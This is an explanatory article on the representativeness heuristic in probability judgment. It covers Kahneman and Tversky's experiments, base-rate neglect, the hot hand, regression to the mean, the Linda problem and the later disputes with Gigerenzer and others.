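# The representativeness heuristic: judging probability by resemblance

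## What it means to judge probability by resemblance

The representativeness heuristic is a rule of thumb in which people judge how likely something is by how well it matches their mental picture of the category it might belong to or the process that might have produced it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the heuristic in 1972 and over the next decade traced a series of errors in probability judgment to it.

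In an early example from Tversky and Kahneman, acquaintances describe a Mr. X as meticulous, introverted, meek and solemn, and people judge how likely he is to be a farmer, salesman, pilot, librarian or physician. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reports that people given such problems put the occupations in the same order whether they rank them by likelihood or by how closely the person fits each stereotype. Mr. X sounds like a librarian, so people think he probably is one. But there are many more farmers than librarians, and any reasonable estimate has to take that into account.

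Probability theory makes the mistake precise. The base rate is how common a category is in the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20 farmers for every librarian. Before we know anything about Mr. X, the odds that he is a librarian rather than a farmer are 1 to 20. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If the description fits 40% of librarians and 4% of farmers, the ratio is 10. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The result is 1/20 × 10 = 1/2, or odds of 1 to 2. The description is good evidence that Mr. X is a librarian, but he is still twice as likely to be a farmer because farmers are so much more common.

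The conjunction rule is that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, because every case of both is also a case of A. If 30 people in a village of 100 are farmers, at most 30 can be farmers who also keep bees.

### What counts as representative

According to Kahneman and Tversky's definition in *Subjective probability* (1972, reprinted 1982), a sample or event seems probable to the extent that it resembles the population it comes from in essential properties and reflects the salient features of the process that generated it.

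Coin tosses show why the definition needs both parts. People consider HTHTTH more likely than HHHHTH, which has too many heads to look like the product of a fair coin. They also consider it more likely than HHHTTT, which has the right number of heads but looks too orderly for chance. All three sequences have the same probability, 1 in 64.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 birth-order problem has the same structure. They told students that a survey of all families with six children in a city had found 72 in which boys and girls were born in the order GBGBBG, and asked them to estimate how many had the order BGBBBB. The two orders are about equally likely, but 75 of the 92 students estimated fewer than 72 for the second, and the median estimate was 30.

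Judging probability by resemblance often works because common things tend to be typical. But something typical can also be rare, as *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed with two questions about weight. In a group of 105 Stanford undergraduates, 68% said that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more representative of a female Stanford student than weighing more than 135 pounds. In a second group of 102, 78% said that more female Stanford students weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125. A one-pound interval near the middle of the distribution is typical of the group, but few people fall inside it.

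The other case concerned Hollywood actresses. In the first group, 65% thought that divorcing more than four times was more representative of an actress than voting Democratic, but 83% of the second group said that more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. Multiple divorce seems representative because it is stereotypically much more common among actresses than among other women, though it can still be rare among actresses.

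Representativeness also differs from availability, the heuristic in which people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of students a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing", and another group a minute to list seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. The first group averaged 6.4 words and the second 2.9, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth place. Separate groups then estimated how many such words four pages of a novel would contain. The median estimate was 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the words with "n" in the sixth place. People gave the "ing" words a higher estimate because those words are easier to recall, not because they resemble a typical word.

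The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer later turned the reasoning behind the actress example into a formula. On their definition a trait is representative of a group when this ratio is high:

P(trait given group) / P(trait given comparison group)

Hair color among the Irish shows how a trait can be representative of a group without being common in it. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with about 1% of people worldwide, so red hair is about 10 times as common among the Irish as it is worldwide. About 50% of Irish people have dark hair, but so do around 85% of people worldwide, which gives a ratio of only about 0.6. Red hair is therefore more representative of the Irish than dark hair is.

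One advantage of the formula is that a researcher can calculate it before asking anyone for a judgment. It also has the same form as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Someone who uses it alone to decide which group a red-haired stranger belongs to is using the right evidence but ignoring the base rate. When judging how common red hair is among the Irish, only the numerator matters, so the comparison group is irrelevant. However, the formula fits the actresses better than the students. A weight of 124 to 125 pounds seems representative of the students because it is near the middle of the group, but it need not be much more common at Stanford than elsewhere.

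### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that people confuse a good match with a high probability through a process they called attribute substitution. A person tries to judge one attribute, such as probability, but a related attribute, such as resemblance, comes to mind more readily. The person then reports the second attribute on the scale meant for the first, usually without noticing the substitution.

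In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) acknowledged that his and Tversky's 1974 review of the field had not defined a heuristic, and that they had used the word at various times for principles, processes and sources of cues. He thought the vagueness had done no harm, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer strongly disagreed. The lecture supplied a definition that applied well beyond judgments of probability. In one experiment Kahneman cited, students reported how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the last month. Their answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, as if students were judging their general happiness by their love lives.

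The account also helps explain when people will get the answer right. Kahneman distinguished fast, automatic intuition from slower, deliberate reasoning, which can overrule intuition but monitors it only loosely. He reported a puzzle of Frederick's in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Half of a group of Princeton students said the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On this view, a person who knows the relevant statistical rule will correct the intuitive judgment only if the rule comes to mind in time, which makes it less surprising that training in statistics helps on some versions of a problem and does little on others.

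The main direct test has one group rank a list of possibilities by resemblance and another group rank the same list by probability. In two well-known cases, about a graduate student called Tom W. and a woman called Linda, the average rankings correlated at .97 and .99. Kahneman found it hard to imagine stronger support. He considered the rival reading that respondents may simply take "probable" to mean something like "fitting", but thought it very unlikely that educated people have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity. That seems right, but the correlations alone are compatible with either reading.

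### Why sample size drops out

If people judge probability by resemblance, they should ignore anything that affects probability but not resemblance. Sample size is the clearest example. A sample with 60% boys differs from a population with 50% boys by ten percentage points, whether the sample contains 15 babies or 15,000. Kahneman and Tversky therefore predicted that sample size would have little or no effect on such judgments. When they asked how likely a group of men was to average more than six feet tall, people gave the same answer for groups of 10, 100 and 1,000.

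Their best-known test is the hospital problem. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies born are boys. Participants had to say which hospital recorded more such days. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* reports that of the 50 participants in the 1972 study, 12 chose the larger hospital, 10 chose the smaller, and 28 said "about the same".

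The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because the daily share of boys varies more when there are fewer births. The standard deviation of that share, the usual measure of spread, is about 13 percentage points for 15 births and 7.5 for 45. With 15 births, more than 60% means at least 10 boys. Fifteen births can occur in 32,768 equally likely sequences of boys and girls, and 4,944 of them, or 15%, include at least 10 boys. With 45 births, more than 60% means at least 28 boys, which has a probability of about 7%. Over a year, the small hospital can expect about 55 days when more than 60% of births are boys, and the large one about 25.

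How many people get this wrong depends a good deal on the wording. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, cite later studies in which the share of correct answers ranged from 0% to 85%. People do better when the two samples differ more in size, when the result is as extreme as possible (all boys, say), and when the larger hospital is listed first among the answers. So people don't always neglect sample size; they seem to have some grasp of the principle but often fail to use it.

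An urn problem illustrates the same point about evidence. An urn contains red and white balls, two-thirds of one color and one-third of the other, and people must judge which color is the majority. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white; another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Most people think the first has stronger evidence for a red majority, because 80% of that sample is red, compared with 60% of the second. But each red ball doubles the odds of a red majority and each white ball halves them, so the odds depend on how many more red balls than white were drawn. The first person drew three more, which gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1. The second drew four more, which gives odds of 16 to 1.

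Professional training offers limited protection against judging probability by resemblance. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971, reprinted 1982), Tversky and Kahneman told 84 researchers at meetings of psychologists about an experiment on 20 subjects that had given a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce (z = 2.23, where z measures distance from the result expected under chance). They then asked how likely a further 10 subjects were to give a significant result on their own. The median answer was .85, but the probability is slightly under one half if the real effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested. With half as many subjects, the expected z shrinks to 2.23 × √(10/20), or about 1.58, just short of the 1.645 that a one-sided test requires. Only 9 of the 84 researchers gave an answer between .4 and .6.

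Tversky and Kahneman called this a belief in the "law of small numbers". The law of large numbers is a theorem that guarantees that very large samples will closely resemble their populations. The researchers who held the belief were extending this guarantee to samples of ten. People who believe this will run studies that are too small and be puzzled when the results fail to repeat.

The gambler's fallacy comes from the same expectation. After a long run of red at roulette, many people think black is due because it would make the sequence look more random. But the wheel doesn't correct itself, and black is no more likely on the next spin than it was before. Later spins only dilute the run's effect on the overall proportion of reds.

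### The hot hand

For about thirty years, the leading real-world illustration of these ideas was basketball. Players and fans believe that a player who has just made several shots has a "hot hand" and is more likely to make the next. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this in 1985. In their study, 26 players from Cornell University's teams each took up to 100 shots from a distance at which that player would make about half. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) reports that the players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gilovich and his colleagues concluded that the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Random sequences contain more runs than people expect, so when fans see a run they decide that something other than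 chance caused it.

Miller and Sanjurjo found a flaw in the arithmetic that almost everyone had missed. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result of every flip that comes straight after a head. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
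| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

In six of the sequences, the person records at least one flip. The average of their shares is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6, which is 5/12 rather than 1/2. The coin is fair, and four of the eight recorded flips, pooled across sequences, are heads. The bias comes from averaging by sequence, which gives HHH, with two recorded heads, the same weight as HTT, with one recorded tail.

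The 1985 analysis had the same bias because it averaged percentages calculated separately for each player. For a player who takes 100 shots, each with an even chance of going in, the expected success rate after three hits is about 8 percentage points below the rate after three misses. A small positive difference was therefore evidence for a hot hand. After correcting for each player's own shooting percentage, Miller and Sanjurjo put the average difference at +13 points, about the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season. Nineteen of the 25 players they could compare shot better after hits. They also corrected a later replication, where the bias is far larger because each player took only 40 shots, and the difference rose from −2 points to +18.

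The size of the hot hand effect is uncertain. The 13-point estimate has a standard error of 4.7, so the data are compatible with anything from about 4 points to about 22. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) reanalyzed the 1985 shots. After correcting for the number of players tested, they found clear evidence of streaks in only one of the 26, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. They also calculated that the controlled shooting experiments were too small to detect streakiness of a realistic size. Free throws in real games suggest a modest effect. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) cites a 2010 study by Jeremy Arkes, covering a full NBA season, in which making the previous free throw raised the chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points.

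Fans might still overestimate the hot hand, though Ritzwoller and Romano judged that nobody had yet measured beliefs and shooting in a way that allows a direct comparison. But the 1985 study can no longer serve as proof that people see streaks where there are none. The coin and birth-order problems are more reliable evidence because the chances are known in advance. The correction may also partly excuse the gambler's fallacy, since someone who watches many short runs of coin flips and gives each run equal weight will find that heads follow heads less than half the time.

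### Do the original results hold up?

In a preregistered experiment, one whose methods and analysis the researchers fixed in advance, 623 people recruited online answered nine of the problems from the 1972 experiments. Eight of the nine results replicated. This is good evidence that people answer this way, but it doesn't show whether substitution is the reason.

The 1971 survey of researchers has had no comparable test. In *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”*, Syed (2023) called the original "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings, and knew of no earlier replication. He was approving a plan by Hong and Feldman to put reworded versions of the questions to laypeople and vary the sample sizes in them to see whether the answers change. The plan was accepted in June 2023, before data collection, and no results seem to have come out by December 2026.

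## Tom W., base rates and regression to the mean

Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires once a description of the case is available. The best-known example comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), which describes a fictional graduate student called Tom W. He was highly intelligent but not truly creative, and he needed order and tidy systems. His writing was dull and mechanical, apart from some corny puns and flashes of science-fiction imagination. He had little sympathy for other people and did not enjoy their company, but had a deep moral sense.

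One group of 69 people, who never saw the sketch, estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were enrolled in each of nine fields. A second group of 65 read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to the typical student in each. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. This group was also told that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom's last year of high school, based on projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots.

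| Field | Estimated share of students | Average rank by similarity | Average rank by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
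| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Judged likelihood correlated .97 with similarity and −.65 with the estimated base rates. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom W. was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education.

The negative correlation is weaker evidence of base-rate neglect than it seems, because Tom W. resembles students in the smaller fields, so similarity and base rate already have a correlation of about −.6 in the table. Stronger evidence is that the likelihood rankings don't favor the large fields more than the similarity rankings do. Someone who took both the sketch and the base rates into account would rank humanities and education, the largest field, higher by likelihood than by similarity, but the psychology students ranked it slightly lower.

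Whether participants were wrong to choose computer science depends on how much better the sketch fits students in that field. On the estimated base rates, the odds of computer science against humanities and education were 7 to 20 before anyone read the sketch. For computer science to be the better guess, the sketch must be more than 20/7, or about 2.9, times as likely to fit a computer science student. If it would fit 9% of computer science students and 3% of students in humanities and education, the ratio is 3 and the odds become 21 to 20 in favor of computer science.

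Nobody measured the real ratio, so the ranking alone doesn't prove an error. Kahneman and Tversky's argument depends on how accurate the students thought projective tests were. Their median estimate was that a first-choice prediction based on such tests would be right 23% of the time. Someone who always answered "humanities and education" would be right about 20% of the time. People with such a low opinion of the tests had little reason to let one sketch outweigh a threefold difference in numbers. Still, 23% is an average over many sketches, and Tom W.'s may be more informative than most. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, added that the problem doesn't say how the researchers picked Tom W., and that the base rate for all graduate students applies only if they picked him at random.

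In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on the unknown ratio, Kahneman and Tversky gave people five sketches of ninth-grade boys who had gone on to graduate school. They told one group that students like themselves got about 55% of such predictions right, and told another group about 27%. Less reliable evidence should push predictions closer to the base rates. The second group's average confidence was lower, at 56% against 70%, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. When people made predictions about a student called Don without any description, their rankings followed the base rates fairly well, with a correlation of .74.

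People also kept trusting the sketch when the facts went against it. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, an earlier version of the paper, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) told the psychology students that Tom W. was training to teach handicapped children and asked them to explain his choice. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate. Most looked for an explanation in his character, such as his deep moral sense.

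### Engineers and lawyers

In another of the 1973 experiments, 85 people read that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that the five descriptions in front of them had been chosen at random from the 100. Another 86 people read the same descriptions but were told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Half of each group gave the probability that each man was an engineer. The other half gave the probability that he was a lawyer, which the researchers converted into the probability that he was an engineer.

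This design gets around the problem of not knowing how informative a description is. The odds that a randomly chosen man is an engineer are 30/70 for the first group and 70/30 for the second. Any description has a single likelihood ratio, which multiplies both, so the final odds should always differ by the same factor:

(70/30) / (30/70) = 5.4

If the first group thinks a man is 50% likely to be an engineer, the second should say 84%. In fact, the average answers were 50% and 55%.

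One description was deliberately uninformative. Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The right answers were therefore close to 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the median answer was 50% in both. Without any description, people correctly answered 30% and 70%, so even an uninformative description led them to ignore the base rates.

### Ignored or underweighted?

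Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank pointed out in *Presentation and Content* (1988) that a small gap between the groups is partly what Bayes' rule predicts when the descriptions are extreme stereotypes. If a description fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the correct answers for the two groups are 99% and 93%, a difference of about 6 points. If it fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the correct answers are 80% and 43%. This is a fair criticism of the five-point average, but it can't explain the answers about Dick, where the gap should have been about 40 points.

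Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested whether people believe that the descriptions are selected at random. The 1973 researchers had invented their descriptions, and readers may have sensed it. People also rarely guess the jobs of randomly selected strangers. A television quiz show in which a panel guesses a guest's profession, for example, will tend to choose guests with unusual ones. Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave 97 German students six descriptions, four of them real. Among students who only read that the selection was random, the gap between the 30% and 70% groups was 9.8 points. It rose to 17.3 points among those who drew each description from an urn themselves. Perfect use of Bayes' rule would have produced a gap of about 28 points.

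Students who used the urn still went only 63% of the way from ignoring the base rates to using them fully, so Gigerenzer overstated the result when he later wrote that the urn made base-rate neglect "disappear". But the change in presentation nearly doubled the effect of the base rate, which is hard to explain if people simply judge by resemblance.

The result for Dick did not always hold either. Gigerenzer compared the available studies and found that people used the base rates when Dick was the first or only man they judged, with gaps of 24 to 37 points. The gap nearly disappeared when most people had already judged several stereotyped descriptions. He suggested that people learned from those descriptions to look for clues in hobbies and politics, and kept doing so when they judged Dick. The 37-point figure comes from a handful of students, but the gaps were 24 and 31 points in the two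 studies in which everyone judged Dick first.

Subject matter also affects how people use base rates. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked students how likely a German soccer team was to have won a match, given its number of wins that season and the score at halftime. The season's record was the base rate, and the students' answers were indistinguishable from Bayesian ones. Soccer fans are used to revising their expectations of a team at halftime.

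Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent. People give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as counts, and when the base rates are more informative than the description. Koehler also argued that few real problems fit Bayes' rule neatly enough for researchers to call a departure from it an error. In a reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), Thomsen and Borgida found most of this persuasive but defended laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. Koehler reported that the commentators agreed that simple conclusions about a general base-rate fallacy are inappropriate. "Underweighted" is therefore a better description than "ignored", and how much people underweight the base rate depends on the task.

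Even when people do neglect base rates, representativeness may not be the cause. In *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* (1984), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel argued that ignoring base rates is conceptually distinct from judging by resemblance. Judging how well Tom W. matches computer scientists is one step, and combining that judgment with the number of computer scientists is another. People could fail at the second step for reasons unrelated to resemblance, such as not seeing why the number is relevant.

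The taxi-cab problem supports her. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* adds that a witness identified the cab as Blue and, in a test under similar conditions, named the right color 80% of the time. According to Simply Psychology's *Base Rate Fallacy*, most people put the probability that the cab was Blue at about 80%. On the standard analysis, the odds that it was Blue are 15/85 × 80/20 = 12/17, or a probability of 41%. People neglect the base rate here even though there is no stereotype for anything to resemble. Gigerenzer disputed that 41% is the only correct answer, and the calculation assumes that Blue and Green cabs are equally prone to accidents.

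*Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions* (Chan and Feldman, 2024) is a plan to repeat all seven of the 1973 studies online, with a target of 800 participants. Chan and Feldman submitted it to Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before researchers collect any data. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published any results.

### Counting people instead

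In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys described to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Almost half said 95%, and the average answer was 56%. Only 18% said 2%, the answer the researchers considered correct.

If the test detects every case, a positive result is 20 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one (100% against 5%). The odds are then 1/999 × 20, or about 1 to 50. The same calculation is easier with natural frequencies, which are the counts one would get by following a single group of people through the test:

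- Of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive.
- Of the 999 healthy people, about 50 also test positive.
- So 1 of the 51 people who test positive has the disease, or about 2%.

The counts make the problem easier because they already contain the base rate. There is only one sick person to count, so nobody has to remember to multiply by 1/1,000. Turning percentages into counts would not have this effect by itself, because someone who hears that "100 of 100 sick people and 5 of 100 healthy people test positive" still has to factor in the base rate separately.

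According to Gigerenzer, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave Stanford undergraduates the Harvard problem, 12% got it right in the original wording and 76% in a version with counts. When students also had to mark the sick people and the positive tests on a grid of squares, 23 of 25 got it right. The version with counts also had the advantage of stating that the test catches every case and that the people tested were a random sample. But Cosmides and Tooby tried several other versions and found that most of the improvement came from the counts.

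Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tested the idea on 15 problems, including the taxi-cab problem. Participants used Bayesian reasoning in about half of the cases with natural frequencies, compared with 16% to 28% with probabilities, depending on how the problem presented the information. Later studies found a smaller benefit. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles found that about 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities.

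These problems matter most in medicine, the courts and intelligence analysis. A doctor who sees the Harvard test result should also consider why the patient took the test. Gigerenzer noted that patients usually come because they have symptoms, so the base rate for the whole population is too low. If 1 in 10 patients with those symptoms has the disease, a positive result raises the probability to 69%. In court, suppose an expert testifies that the culprit's blood type occurs in 1% of people and that the defendant has it. In a city of 100,000 people, about 1,000 have that blood type, so it would be wrong to conclude from the match alone that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann (1987) named this error the prosecutor's fallacy, and found that fewer students committed it when the evidence came with the number of people who would match. In *Psychology of Intelligence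 Analysis*, which the CIA published in 1999, Richards Heuer gave a military version of the taxi-cab problem. A pilot identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian in an area where 85% of the jets are Vietnamese. The pilot is right 80% of the time, so the probability that the jet is Cambodian is again 41%.

### Predictions that are too extreme

The same mistake can affect predictions of a number, such as a student's grades. With no information about a student, the best guess is the average. With perfect information, it is the student's actual grade. With anything in between, the best guess lies between the two. In the simplest statistical model, the rule is:

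predicted distance from average = correlation × observed distance from average

If a test has a correlation of .5 with grades, a student who scores two standard deviations above average on the test should be predicted to earn grades one standard deviation above average. The prediction is less extreme than the test score because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one when the two are imperfectly correlated.

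Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave three groups the same ten percentile scores and asked them to predict each student's grade point average. One group believed the scores were percentile ranks in grade point average, so they only had to convert from one scale to another. Another group believed the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which results varied with the student's mood and sleep. For every 10 percentile points, the predicted grade rose by 0.30 in the group with actual grades and by 0.29 in the group with the unreliable test, which suggests that people treated the test score as if it were the grade itself.

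The remaining group believed the scores measured sense of humor, and their predicted grades rose by only 0.22 for every 10 points. This fits the idea that people predict by resemblance, because a good sense of humor doesn't look much like academic ability. But their predictions still implied a correlation with grades of about .70, although the instructions said that humor could not predict grades with high accuracy.

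Experienced judges did no better. Officers who selected candidates for officer training in the Israeli army predicted the final grades of more than 200 candidates. They knew their predictions correlated only .20 to .40 with the results, so the predictions should have been bunched around the average. Instead, they were spread out almost exactly like the real grades, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

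People can be more confident in a prediction when they have less reason to be. In another experiment, participants predicted grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They learned that all the tests were equally good predictors, but that one pair was highly correlated and the other was not. They were more confident with the correlated pair, whose scores usually agreed. But a test that mostly repeats another adds little information. If each test has a correlation of .4 with grades, two uncorrelated tests together have a correlation of .57 with grades, while two tests with a correlation of .8 with each other reach only .42. Kahneman and Tversky called this unwarranted confidence the "illusion of validity".

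Regression to the mean can also mislead people about cause and effect. Instructors at a flight school had followed psychologists' advice to praise every well-executed maneuver. They concluded that the advice was wrong, because pilots praised highly for a difficult maneuver usually did worse on the next one.

Suppose a pilot's skill never changes and neither praise nor criticism has any effect. Each maneuver scores 40, 50 or 60 points by luck, with equal probability. The instructor praises every 60 and criticizes every 40.

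| Score | Instructor's response | Average next score | Chance the next score is worse | Chance the next score is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Praise | 50 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 40 | Criticism | 50 | 0 | 2/3 |

Praise seems to lower the pilot's score by 10 points and criticism seems to raise it by 10, although neither has any effect. Even if praise helped a little, adding 2 points to the next score, the average after a 60 would still fall to 52. To find out whether praise works, the instructors would have had to withhold it after some of the good maneuvers and compare the scores that followed.

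Kahneman and Tversky asked their psychology graduate students what a psychologist should tell the instructors. Some suggested that praise might make pilots overconfident, and others doubted the instructors' impressions. None mentioned regression, although all of them had almost certainly studied it in their statistics courses.

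## The Linda problem and the dispute over frequencies

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. The best-known example is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people who read this description think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

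Critics could defend the answers about Tom W. because nobody knew how much better his sketch fitted computer scientists than other students. That defence doesn't work for the Linda problem, because the conjunction rule makes "bank teller" at least as probable as "feminist bank teller", whatever someone believes about Linda. The rule is the sharpest test of the heuristic because adding a detail that fits the sketch can increase resemblance without increasing probability. When 88 students ranked the possibilities by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% put "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" next and "bank teller" last.

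### The 1983 experiments

Tversky and Kahneman began with indirect tests, in which one group judged the feminist bank teller and another group judged the bank teller. They expected people who saw both statements to notice the problem and correct themselves, so they went on to direct tests, in which the same people judged both. In the subtle version, participants ranked a list of eight statements about Linda by probability, and the two critical statements were somewhere in the list. Training in statistics made almost no difference:

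| Participants | Share who committed the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no background in statistics | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses | 85% |

In the transparent version, 142 undergraduates saw only the two critical statements, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Another 58 students read an argument for each answer, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Of these students, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. Training did help in a transparent test that asked people to rate both statements on a scale. The fallacy rate was 82% among undergraduates but 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

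Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians problems about patients, including a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, but partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers confronted another group of 24 physicians with their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

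The sketch is essential to the Linda problem. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. But people can also commit the fallacy without a personality sketch if the two parts of the conjunction seem connected. In another problem, about a Mr. F. chosen at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The rate fell to 29% when the conjunction was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and a different man was over 55.

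### Did people misunderstand the question?

Many critics have argued that participants gave a sensible answer to a different question. They may have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible". A mathematical reading makes the sketch of Linda irrelevant, so a cooperative reader might look for a meaning that gives it a purpose. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word to an imaginary person who spoke limited German. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical. In another study, students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the sketch a purpose before the question about probability. The fallacy rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were also thinking aloud.

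These results show that context matters, but not every paraphrase justifies the answer. The most common one was "possibility", and if it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, it is also possible that she is a bank teller.

Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable." When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, although a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever that bet does. Hertwig and Gigerenzer noted that this share is well below the usual rate, as their explanation predicts. But more than half of the students still chose the worse bet.

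Tversky and Kahneman also described a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it came up on successive rolls in a series of 20. The main options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra G at the front, so whenever it comes up, the shorter one does too. From any given roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of 2/243 (0.8%) and the longer 4/729 (0.5%). But the longer one has a larger share of greens, so it looks more typical of this die. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cited a suggestion that students may have ignored the order and considered only the numbers of reds and greens, which would make the longer option more likely (8.2% versus 4.1%). This may explain some of the choices, although the instructions asked for a sequence.

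Another objection is that people hear "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", because the other option mentions feminism. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reported that between 20% and 50% of participants read it this way. When Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out this reading with the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the fallacy rate fell from 82% to 57%. Other researchers' results ranged from no improvement to a drop from 75% to 21%. The objection doesn't apply to the physicians, who had read that the patient could have more than one of the symptoms. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had understood each symptom as one of several the patient could have.

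People may also misread "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues, so "bank tellers and feminists" might mean everyone who is either. This reading is less plausible for the original wording, which said that Linda "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The ambiguity became important later, when researchers began to ask about groups of women.

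The most radical objection comes from statisticians who define probability as long-run frequency. On their view, a single event, such as Linda being a bank teller, has no probability, so no answer about it can violate the rules. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that the conjunction rule rests on logic, because A must be true whenever "A and B" is true. They added that most people would agree that a patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would call the opposite claim a mistake. The objection also doesn't apply to the die problem, because the die can be rolled indefinitely and even a strict frequentist can assign probabilities to its rolls.

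### The 1996 exchange

*On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* replied to several years of criticism from Gigerenzer, whose answer appeared in the same issue of *Psychological Review*. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996), he argued that Kahneman and Tversky picked a rule of probability first and then added a story, as if the story made no difference to what counts as good reasoning. He thought that people reason intelligently when they work out what an ambiguous question means, and that a narrow norm wrongly counts this as an error.

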